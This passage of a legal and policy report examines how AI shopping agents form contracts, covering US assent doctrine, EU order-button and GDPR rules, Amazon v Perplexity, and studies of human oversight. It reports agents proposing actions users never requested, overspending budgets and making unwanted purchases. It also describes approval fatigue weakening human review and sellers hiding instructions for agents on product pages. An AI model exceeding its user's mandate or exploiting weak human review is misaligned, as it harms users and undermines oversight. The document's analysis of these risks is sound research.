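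The law firm FBT Gibbons argues that where checkout happens affects which terms bind. If the purchase happens inside a chat window, the seller has less control over how its terms appear and knows less about what the user saw. If the agent goes through the seller's own checkout, the terms at least appear in a familiar form. An order sent directly from one computer system to another may be easy to prove, but it may leave hardly any proof of assent to the standard terms.

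A user's silence during an objection window does not count as assent, because *Berman* requires some action and Mara took none while she was on the plane. The notice could still help the dealer if it set out the terms and she read it, because she would then have let the agent go ahead knowing what it was about to accept.

### Where the assent lies under standing authority

With standing authority, the assent could lie in Mara's instruction on Monday or in the agent's click at 3 a.m. on Thursday.

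When Mara gave the instruction on Monday, no dealer had been chosen, so she had no dealer's terms to accept. The supplier's set-up page may have said that the agent could accept sellers' terms on her behalf, but that would be permission to accept terms later, not acceptance of a particular dealer's arbitration clause. In *Chabolla*, the Ninth Circuit said it would be improper to treat a click on one screen as assent to a notice on the next. Here the click and the notice are three days apart and involve different companies. The permission itself must also bind Mara. If the supplier put it behind a faint gray link, it could fail for the same reason as the terms in *Berman*.

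The agent's click came at the right moment, with the dealer's terms available, but no person made it. *Berman* relies on a general rule that conduct counts as assent only if the party intends the conduct and has reason to know that others may take it as agreement. Software has no intentions or knowledge in that sense, so the dealer has to rely on Mara's. She did intend the agent to buy something, and anyone who shops online has reason to know that buying usually involves accepting terms.

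The most convincing answer is that setting up the agent gives it power to accept terms, and its click uses that power. If Mara's brother signs the dealer's form when he collects a phone for her, she is bound by it even if she has never read it, provided that signing it was part of the errand. The question is then which terms the errand covers. Delivery and warranty terms clearly belong to buying a phone, but a clause that turns a single purchase into a monthly subscription doesn't. FBT Gibbons expects disputes over that kind of clause.

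Agents also click buttons that don't place orders. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *When You Reject Cookies, You Might Be Agreeing to Arbitration* (2026) discusses a suit against the retailer Harbor Freight by a visitor who had pressed "Reject All Cookies". The court treated that click as acceptance of the site's terms, including the arbitration clause, because the banner said that pressing any of its buttons meant accepting them. An agent comparing phone prices for Mara at forty shops might dismiss forty such banners. Her permission to buy a phone plausibly includes accepting the terms of the shop that sells it, but it is much harder to argue that it covers the terms of the other thirty-nine.

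### Whether notice to software counts

US courts judge whether a notice is conspicuous to a human reader by examining type size, colour, clutter and how a shopper's eyes would move down the page. An agent that reads the page's underlying text receives a pale grey link as easily as a red headline, so it may receive a notice that would fail the test for a person. If the agent's reading counts as Mara's, the conspicuousness requirement gives her very little protection.

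If Mara's brother had acted for her, agency law would settle the matter, because what a human agent learns on the job generally counts as known to the principal. Courts could extend that rule to software, but American law mostly treats programs as instruments, which have no knowledge to pass on. A dealer that calls the software a mere tool to show that Mara made the order can't easily claim that it was also her informed representative and so gave her notice of the terms.

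Only Virginia and Maryland have enacted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which addresses this problem directly. It covers deals in software and other computer information, so it could apply to an app that Mara's agent licenses but not to an ordinary sale of a phone. The Code of Virginia's *Opportunity to review* (2004) provides that software has had a chance to review a term if a "reasonably configured electronic agent" could have reacted to it. Under the Code of Virginia's *Manifesting assent* (2000), the software then assents if its operations indicate acceptance in the circumstances, even if no person has seen the term.

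The definition of "conspicuous" in the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000) follows the same approach. A term aimed at software is conspicuous if a reasonably configured agent could take it into account without human review, or if the agent can't proceed without responding to it. In 2000, a seller would probably have needed to put an important term in a format that the buyer's program could recognise. An AI agent can read ordinary legal prose, so almost any legible page might now qualify under the same wording.

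South Africa's *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act* (2002) keeps a minimum role for people. It presumes that a party using an electronic agent is bound by the terms of the agreement, whether or not that party reviewed them. But a party dealing with the other side's electronic agent is not bound unless a natural person representing that party could have reviewed the terms beforehand. In a fully automated deal, Mara both uses an agent and deals with one, and the exception overrides the presumption. She would not be bound by terms that existed only in messages between the two programs. Terms on a public web page would probably bind her even if she was asleep when her agent accepted them, because it is enough that a person could have read them.

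Older American cases on automated access to websites give sellers some support. In the Second Circuit's *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc* (2004), Verio's software queried Register.com's database of domain-name owners every day, and each answer arrived with conditions on how Verio could use the data. Verio argued that it had never agreed to them. The court compared Verio to someone who learns that the apples on a stand cost 50 cents and keeps taking one each day without paying, according to LexPlug's *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc*. In a later case about a company called Cairo, the court inferred from the repeated visits of Cairo's software that the company knew the site's terms, according to Mondaq's *Spiders Have to Play by the Rules*.

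A company therefore can't avoid a site's terms just by sending software to visit it. But both decisions depend on repeated visits, and Mara's agent visited the dealer once. They fit a firm whose purchasing agent orders from the same supplier every week, but only for terms that haven't changed. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a routine order placed after the supplier has changed its limitation of liability, with nobody reviewing the new wording. The firm wouldn't know about that change just because it had accepted the earlier terms.

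### Two clauses Mara never saw

Suppose Mara and the dealer are both in California. At 3 a.m. her agent reaches the dealer's checkout, where a readable sentence above the "place order" button says that placing an order means agreeing to the linked terms. The terms make all sales final and require disputes to go to arbitration. The agent places the order, and Mara's receipt mentions neither clause. The phone arrives with a battery that lasts an hour, the dealer refuses a refund, and Mara sues. The dealer asks the court to send the case to arbitration.

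The terms on the page would have bound Mara if she had pressed the button herself. The dealer argues that they also bind her when her agent presses it. She sent the agent to buy a phone online, and nobody can buy one from this shop without accepting its terms, so authority to buy must include authority to accept them. The dealer also had no way to tell the agent's click from a person's. If Mara escapes the terms, any shopper could keep the purchase and avoid the terms by having software press the button. A judge raised a similar concern in a case described in Vedder's *Recent Decision Provides Roadmap to Compel Arbitration of Claims Asserted by Minors*, enforcing an app's arbitration clause against a child partly because users could otherwise avoid arbitration by having someone else create their accounts.

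Mara would reply that the test exists to make sure a person had a fair chance to see the terms. The dealer's sentence was readable, but only the software had a chance to see it, because the dealer's terms were not in front of her on Monday. She told the agent what to buy and how much to spend, and said nothing about giving up her right to go to court. She also had less reason to expect such a clause in a one-off purchase than when opening an account. She could add that the child in the app case was different because the family had affirmatively agreed to conspicuous terms.

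She could also argue that the terms are unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. American courts usually look for unfairness both in how the parties made the contract and in what it provides. FBT Gibbons thinks the user's absence from the checkout strengthens the argument that the contract was made unfairly, because sellers normally answer that the customer could have read the terms and chose to go on. Her absence doesn't make the terms harsher, so Mara would still have to show that this arbitration clause is unusually one-sided.

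On these facts the dealer probably has the better case on arbitration. Mara chose a method of buying that left her out of the checkout, and she could have told the agent to stop and show her any terms. Her argument that an agent needs special permission to give up the right to sue also conflicts with federal law, which requires courts to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the US Supreme Court rejected a Kentucky rule that someone acting under a power of attorney could agree to arbitration only if the document expressly allowed it. But this prediction depends heavily on how visible the notice on the dealer's page was. If it had been as faint as the one in *Berman*, Mara should win, since it would be odd for a dealer to benefit from poor design because the shopper used software.

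The no-refund clause may matter less than it seems. Even without it, Mara has no general right under US law to return a phone because she has changed her mind. If it is part of the contract, the dealer must still persuade the arbitrator that "all sales final" applies even if the phone doesn't work properly.

The outcome would probably be different if Mara had bought from a business in the European Union. A no-refund clause can't remove her 14-day right to withdraw. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms also lists consumer terms that courts may regard as unfair, including clauses that force consumers into certain kinds of arbitration and clauses that bind them irrevocably to terms they had no real opportunity to get to know before the contract. The directive doesn't specify whether giving a consumer's software that opportunity counts as giving it to the consumer.

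## Where the law or the seller still requires a person to act

Under the UN texts and UETA, a court can't reject Mara's 3 a.m. purchase merely because nobody reviewed it. Narrower rules still require a person to act at particular moments, and an agent that skips such a step can leave the seller with a contract it can't enforce. Some of these rules exclude software almost completely, such as the German requirement that a notary take part in a sale of land. For ordinary online shopping, the most important rule is a European one about the button that places the order.

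### The EU order button

Article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive covers online orders that require a consumer to pay a trader. Directly before the order, the trader must clearly show the product's main characteristics, the total price and, for a continuing contract, its duration. The trader must also ensure that the consumer, when ordering, "explicitly acknowledges that the order implies an obligation to pay". If the consumer orders by pressing a button or using a similar function, it must be labelled only "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous, such as "buy now". If the trader doesn't meet the acknowledgement or label requirement, the consumer is not bound by the contract or order.

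Legislators wrote the rule with subscription traps in mind, websites that seemed to offer free recipes or horoscopes and then sent a bill. The rule doesn't apply to sales between firms or between private people. It does apply to flights and train tickets, which most of the directive's other rules don't cover.

The EU's Court of Justice read the labelling rule strictly in *Fuhrmann-2* (C-249/21, 2022). A man reserved four double rooms at a German hotel through Booking.com by pressing a button marked "Buchung abschließen" ("complete booking"). He didn't turn up, and the hotel's owner, Fuhrmann-2, charged him €2,240. The hotel stood to lose this money even though the button was on Booking.com's site. The Court held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the booking process made the cost obvious. It left the German court to decide whether "booking" necessarily implies payment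 in everyday German, which that court had already doubted because people also book things that are free.

*Conny* (C-400/22, 2024) concerned a company that helps tenants recover excess rent. A tenant in Berlin signed up on its website, where the order button didn't mention payment. Conny's fee was a third of a year's savings on the rent, due only if it succeeded. When Conny pursued the landlords, they argued that the button made its contract with the tenant invalid, so it had no right to claim. The Court held that the button must mention the obligation to pay even if the consumer may never owe anything. But it added that the consumer can still confirm the order, which weakened the landlords' argument because the tenant did not want to get out of the contract.

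The sanction therefore protects only the buyer. If the acknowledgement was defective, Mara can keep the phone if she likes it or deny that she owes anything for it if she doesn't. Unlike the right to withdraw, Article 8(2) has no 14-day deadline and covers hotel rooms booked for a fixed date.

### Whether an agent can acknowledge the duty to pay

The 2011 directive doesn't specify whether the consumer must give the acknowledgement personally. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July paper for the think tank CERRE, Busch (2026) found it unsettled whether an agent can acknowledge the payment obligation for the consumer or the consumer must confirm it separately.

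The directive's wording and purpose both support requiring a personal act. The consumer, defined as a natural person, must acknowledge the obligation. The acknowledgement must also come when the consumer places the order, which seems to exclude Mara's instruction on Monday. The label is there to make someone stop and notice the cost, and in *Fuhrmann-2* the Court asked what the words would mean to an average consumer. When an agent presses the button at 3 a.m., no person sees those words. On this reading, EU traders can't hold consumers to purchases made under standing authority.

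The opposing argument is that people have always been able to buy through someone else. If Mara's brother orders the phone for her and presses "buy now", it would be surprising if she could refuse to pay because she didn't press the button herself. The directive mostly leaves the formation of contracts to national rules, which allow one person to make a contract on another's behalf. Mara also knew that she would have to pay, because she told the agent to spend up to €400. The directive doesn't let consumers waive their rights, but a supplier could answer that Mara waived nothing and had the agent make the acknowledgement for her.

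The second reading is more convincing for Mara's phone than for other errands. Suppose she asks her agent to find a free trial of a photo editor, and it signs her up for one that becomes a paid subscription after a week. She never agreed to pay, and the only warning went to her agent. A court could accept an agent's acknowledgement only where the user's instruction shows that they expected to pay. But the text contains no such distinction, so a trader that relies on an agent's click takes a risk on every sale.

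Per-deal confirmation reduces the risk but may not remove it. Article 8(2) puts the duty on the dealer, but Mara taps a button on the supplier's screen, which the dealer neither designed nor sees. If the button reads "approve", a court following *Fuhrmann-2* might find that the word doesn't necessarily mean paying. A button reading "Buy now for €370", directly below the phone's main features, would be much safer. The directive makes no exception for buttons provided by someone working for the buyer, though the dealer could argue that the supplier, unlike Booking.com, does work for the buyer, who should therefore bear the consequences of a badly worded button. Dealers that want these orders have good reason to settle the wording with the supplier by contract.

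Some agents click through a shop's site much as a person would, but others send the order through a programming interface, a channel for messages between computer systems, where there is no button. Busch argues that this makes it structurally impossible to comply with rules written for screens. That may be too strong for the order button rule, because the directive requires a label only "if" ordering involves a button or similar function. The seller must obtain an explicit acknowledgement either way. An order message could include a field stating that the buyer accepts an obligation to pay €370, which might be enough if courts accept acknowledgement by an agent. If they require the consumer's own acknowledgement, the message would need to include proof that Mara confirmed the cost.

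Busch would like the law to clarify that an agent can give the acknowledgement, and would build such steps into the protocols that shops and agents share. CERRE's project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer, although the paper presents its views as Busch's own. The same difficulty arises with a newer rule, which since June 2026 has required EU traders to provide an online withdrawal function, usually a button. Busch suggests an equivalent that agents could call directly.

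### The UK rule and UK guidance

The United Kingdom kept the order-button rule after leaving the EU. Regulation 14 of the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 has nearly the same wording as the EU rule and the same sanction. UK courts may take account of *Fuhrmann-2* and *Conny* but don't have to follow them, and the question about agents is just as open in the UK.

In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers. Its central point is that a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A phone dealer whose agent misstates the returns policy can't blame the software's developer. The authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The guidance is about agents that businesses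 deploy, so it is much less help to a dealer that wants to know whether Mara's agent may press the order button.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, took a similar position in a January 2026 report on agentic AI. It said organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, however independently the agents work.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

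The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a draft regulation published on 11 November, contains the first EU rules written for agents that make contracts for consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the draft, and its rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

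The proposed Digital Fairness Act defines an automated system as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user without needing human intervention. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report, adds that the rules still cover a system if the user approves every purchase. A supplier therefore couldn't avoid them by adding an "approve" button. According to the law firm Bristows, whose analysis CIOtrends cites, simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules could also fall within the definition.

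Article 26 deals with the choice of arrangement. As William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains, a consumer who first uses an agent must expressly choose one of these settings:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes;
- confirm only contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price;
- do without confirmation.

These settings correspond to per-deal confirmation, a threshold for approval and standing authority. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) mentions time limits as another possible criterion. The consumer could change the setting at any time, and the supplier would have to send a lasting record of the choice. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show key information, including the price and the seller's identity. There is no separate setting for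 an objection window. Because the deal goes ahead if the user stays silent, the consumer would presumably have to choose to do without confirmation.

The strictest provision requires the agent to disclose the facts and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose, if the supplier receives payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller. Suppose Mara has turned confirmation off and a dealer pays the supplier to promote its phones. The agent could buy from another dealer without asking her, but it would have to tell her about the payment and get her confirmation before buying from the dealer that made it.

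It is harder to tell how the approval requirement applies to commissions and retailers' own assistants. According to CIOtrends, Bristows thinks it is unclear whether a commission due only after a completed sale is payment for "proposing" a contract. William Fry points out that a retailer's own assistant has an interest in selling the retailer's goods, so it might never be able to buy them without asking the consumer. Amazon's assistant can already buy a product automatically at a target price. If that is right, consumers in the EU would have to approve each order if Amazon offered them this feature.

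The proposal indirectly supports acknowledgement by an agent, because letting consumers turn confirmation off would make little sense if they still had to acknowledge every payment in person. However, according to William Fry, Article 2 leaves the validity, formation and effect of contracts to national law. The Consumer Rights Directive would also remain in force, with amendments. The amendments that Lewis Silkin's *EU Consumer Law Gets A Trim* (2026) describes mostly shorten what traders must tell consumers, for example about in-app purchases of up to €50. A trader would therefore be unwise to rely on a setting under Article 26 alone to satisfy Article 8(2).

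Article 27 would relax some information duties when both sides use automated systems, which should help with orders that are never shown on a screen. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services. William Fry also notes that the ban on manipulative design is written for interfaces that deceive consumers, with no mention of sellers that manipulate the agent itself, for instance by hiding instructions on a product page. A breach of the new rules would count as an unfair commercial practice, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in widespread cross-border cases.

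### When the trader's software decides about a person

The order button concerns a person on the buyer's side, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may require one on the seller's side. Suppose Mara's agent applies to pay for the phone in instalments, and the dealer's software checks her credit and refuses. Article 22 covers how the dealer reached its decision about her, so it makes no difference whether Mara approved the application.

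Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Refusing an ordinary cash sale of a phone would rarely affect Mara that significantly, since she can buy one elsewhere. But European data protection authorities accept that personalised pricing could qualify if the price is high enough to prevent someone from buying.

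A person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if that person can influence the result. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely passes on the software's answer doesn't count. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023 to Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

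A company also can't avoid the rule by buying a score from another company and having its own employee sign the refusal. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a German credit agency produced a score and a bank refused the loan. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

Under the exceptions in Article 22, a trader may decide by software alone if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly, taking into account whether a less intrusive method would work, so speed and cost alone may not be enough. A firm with thousands of applications to sort has a better case for necessity than one with ten. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the contract exception so that it could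 apply even where a person could have made the decision.

A trader that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The dealer's software may therefore refuse to let Mara pay in instalments at 3 a.m. without human involvement, provided that someone with the power to reverse the refusal is available when she asks. She can also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that disclosing the algorithm alone would not be enough.

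The UK has moved further towards allowing automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Traders can generally make significant decisions this way without relying on one of the old exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

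Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their output, override it and stop them, but a person doesn't normally have to approve each result. The article applies only to high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life and health insurance, but not general shopping agents. It was due to apply from August 2026. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, it starts on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

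### Contracts and websites that insist on a person

A counterparty can require a person to act even where the law doesn't. Firms do this in their framework agreements, like the hotel chain that required its purchasing manager to approve large laundry orders. Such clauses often don't define approval. If the manager sets a monthly budget and lets an agent approve orders within it, the chain may think it has complied, while the laundry supplier thinks a person has checked each order. A better clause would specify who must act, when, and what that person must see first. Also, if the supplier regularly delivers on unapproved orders and the chain regularly pays, the chain will find it hard to invoke the clause later against an order it regrets.

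Websites can restrict agents through their standard terms. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has prohibited buy-for-me agents and any automated process that tries to place orders "without human review", unless eBay gives permission. Having a person confirm each purchase may not satisfy this clause, because it bans automated tools in general and gives unreviewed orders only as an example. An agent that finds a phone and waits for Mara to tap to approve the purchase may still count as an automated tool. If Mara opened her eBay account herself, she accepted the terms then, so eBay doesn't need to prove that an agent could accept them for her.

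A user who breaks such a ban mostly risks a cancelled order or a closed account. It is less certain whether the sale is binding. Like the hotel chain's approval clause, a ban in the parties' agreement could give the seller a ground for disputing the sale. The seller's position would be weaker if it shipped the phone knowing that an agent had ordered it. Mara would have even more trouble using the ban to get out of the sale, because it exists for the seller's benefit and she broke it.

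For event tickets, legislation backs the seller's restrictions. The US BOTS Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around a ticket site's security controls or purchase limits, and EU law prohibits traders from reselling tickets if they used automated tools to get around purchase limits when buying them. Both laws target bulk buying and evasion, so an agent that buys two seats within the site's rules doesn't break either law.

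### Amazon v Perplexity

Sellers of ordinary goods have no such statute, and Amazon instead tried to use computer-crime law against Perplexity. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). It can also log into the user's account and place an order.

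Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant entered password-protected customer accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon also complained of security risks and said Perplexity had ignored requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon's main claims relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California statute.

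The deciding question in the case was whether the customers' permission was enough without Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California found on 9 March 2026 that it probably wasn't. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues.

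The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. But the judge suspended the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. On 16 March the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The order therefore seems never to have stopped Perplexity's Comet browser from shopping on Amazon.

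On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the computer fraud statute applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held that the user, with the Assistant's help, "accesses" Amazon, not Perplexity. Amazon's lack of consent therefore did not matter, since Perplexity was probably not accessing anything in the statute's sense.

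The court also found that the other conditions for an injunction, including irreparable harm and the public interest, favoured Perplexity, according to Retail Insight Network. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court rejected its latest request and left the August ruling in place. That ruling decided only whether Perplexity had to stop while the case continued.

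The decision makes it harder for a seller in the western states to use the federal statute against the supplier of an agent like Comet, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. Amazon can still try to detect and block them, and it can enforce its terms against customers. Treating the user as the visitor may even help Amazon enforce those terms, because Mara can hardly claim that someone else made a forbidden visit. In Europe, the Digital Fairness Act would stop sellers from forcing consumers to use an agent, but as William Fry notes, it wouldn't require sellers to allow one.

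The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to the facts before it, including that the Assistant can't operate wholly independently and relies on direction from the user. Mara's agent places its order on Thursday while she is asleep, acting on a single instruction she gave on Monday. Amazon could argue that her instruction is too remote for her to be the one accessing its site at 3 a.m.

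## How well people check what an agent puts before them

A person's approval is a useful safeguard only if they look at what they approve. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how people treat online terms. Most of the evidence on AI agents dates from 2025 and 2026, little of it involves real purchases, and some of the most detailed figures come from a company that sells agents.

### Reading online terms

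In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle is the work of reading and understanding the terms, not the effort of getting to them. A link to the dealer's terms on Mara's approval screen may therefore help to bind her to them, but she will rarely read enough to know what they say.

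In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing "quick join". Those who opened the documents spent an average of 73 seconds on the privacy policy, which would take about 30 minutes to read, and 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would take about 16. Jeff Sovern noted on a consumer law blog that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class and that the terms required them to hand over their first-born child. Fortune (2016) reported that 98% missed such "gotcha" clauses. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes a later experiment with 500 adults aged 50 and over, in which 83% accepted terms that obliged them to give up a kidney or an eyeball.

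The software shoppers were real customers, and they read even less than the students, who may have rushed through a classroom exercise. Still, an approval screen is far shorter than a licence agreement, so these results don't show that Mara would overlook a price or a seller's name. Studies of the requests agents make are closer to her situation.

### Approving an agent's requests

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reported an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do object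 when they have an opinion about what they are reading. But 62% have at some point turned off the requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits what Anthropic's engineers call "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone spending their own money.

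*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

A study of everyday errands is a better comparison for Mara's case. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to review every action approved the unrequested ones 40% of the time. They approved $12 of travel insurance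 35% of the time and a $25 airport lounge pass 32% of the time, although each request showed the price. On average, they spent about eight seconds on each action.

A second group in Yan's study saw only ten requests, because an automated reviewer had already cleared eight routine actions. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of these. A third group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

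Some of that last difference may be due to selection, since anyone who chose "never" for a type of action saw no requests for it. But even counting the actions that "never" rules stopped, the third group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, against 60% in the group that saw everything. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel protected, although the study didn't test that explanation. People can also want an action they didn't request. Most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. The lounge pass is a better test of approval, but no real money was at stake when people bought it.

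### What people miss when they supervise

Over-reliance on automation means accepting a system's output without checking it enough. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied it on mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box or an extra item slipped into the cart. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone. They each supervised eight more by watching recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, and could stop the recordings.

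Participants avoided ten of the sixteen designs more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, did equally well on four and did worse on two. The share who avoided the pre-ticked box rose from 33% to 80%. These percentages are rough, because only about eleven people faced each design in each condition. Much of the improvement came from caution, as people often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, without having spotted the trick.

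However, participants mostly looked at what the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and decided they were too small. Tang and colleagues also observed that people almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. This supports asking Mara before the purchase, but a request at that point directs her attention to the one phone the agent chose, not to the thirty it rejected.

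People are also poor judges of how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's work by running tests and inspecting its output. They often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A supplier that asks users whether they feel in control therefore learns little about how well they check.

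### How often agents make deals their users would reject

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the budget experiment that Gilbert + Tobin describes. A buying agent and a selling agent negotiated the prices of 50 products, all of them electronic devices, vehicles or homes. The law firm's summary wrongly describes agents searching online shops for a phone. The buying agent was given its user's budget, and the selling agent was given the wholesale cost. The experiment tested nine models in both roles, with five budgets for each product.

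How often buying agents exceeded the budget depended heavily on the model. The rate was 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 6.3% for the much older GPT-3.5. It was between 0.5% and 3% for GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models, and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. The 10% figure therefore applies to the weakest agents. No model overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price. Some of the lower budgets didn't cover the seller's cost, so the buying agent should have declined the deal in those cases.

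The claim that the rate approaches 20% with a mid-range budget is harder to trace. Zhu and colleagues write that overspending was more serious with relatively low budgets. The closest figure they discuss, almost 18.5%, is for selling agents that ran on Qwen2.5-7B and accepted prices below cost.

A card limit doesn't stop an agent from bargaining badly within the budget. In the same experiment, the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the budgets where agents bargained least than at those where they bargained hardest. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. Some of the weaker models paid more than the retail price after telling the seller their budget.

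In December 2025, Anthropic tested agents with real goods (*Project Deal*, 2026). It gave 69 employees $100 each, and they told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting them. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated the deals at about 4. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned, a mistake the user would almost certainly have caught if asked to approve the purchase.

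An approval request would have helped less with another problem, which is that participants couldn't tell from a deal that a better agent would have got a better price. In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06. They were volunteers trading with colleagues, so a market with professional sellers could easily be harsher.

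Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) allows larger experiments of this type. It simulates a market where agents search, enquire, negotiate and pay, and it measures how much consumers gain and how easily sellers can manipulate the agents. But its consumers are synthetic, so it can't show whether a real person would have approved a deal.

Tests with newer models suggest that agents still often buy something that isn't quite right:

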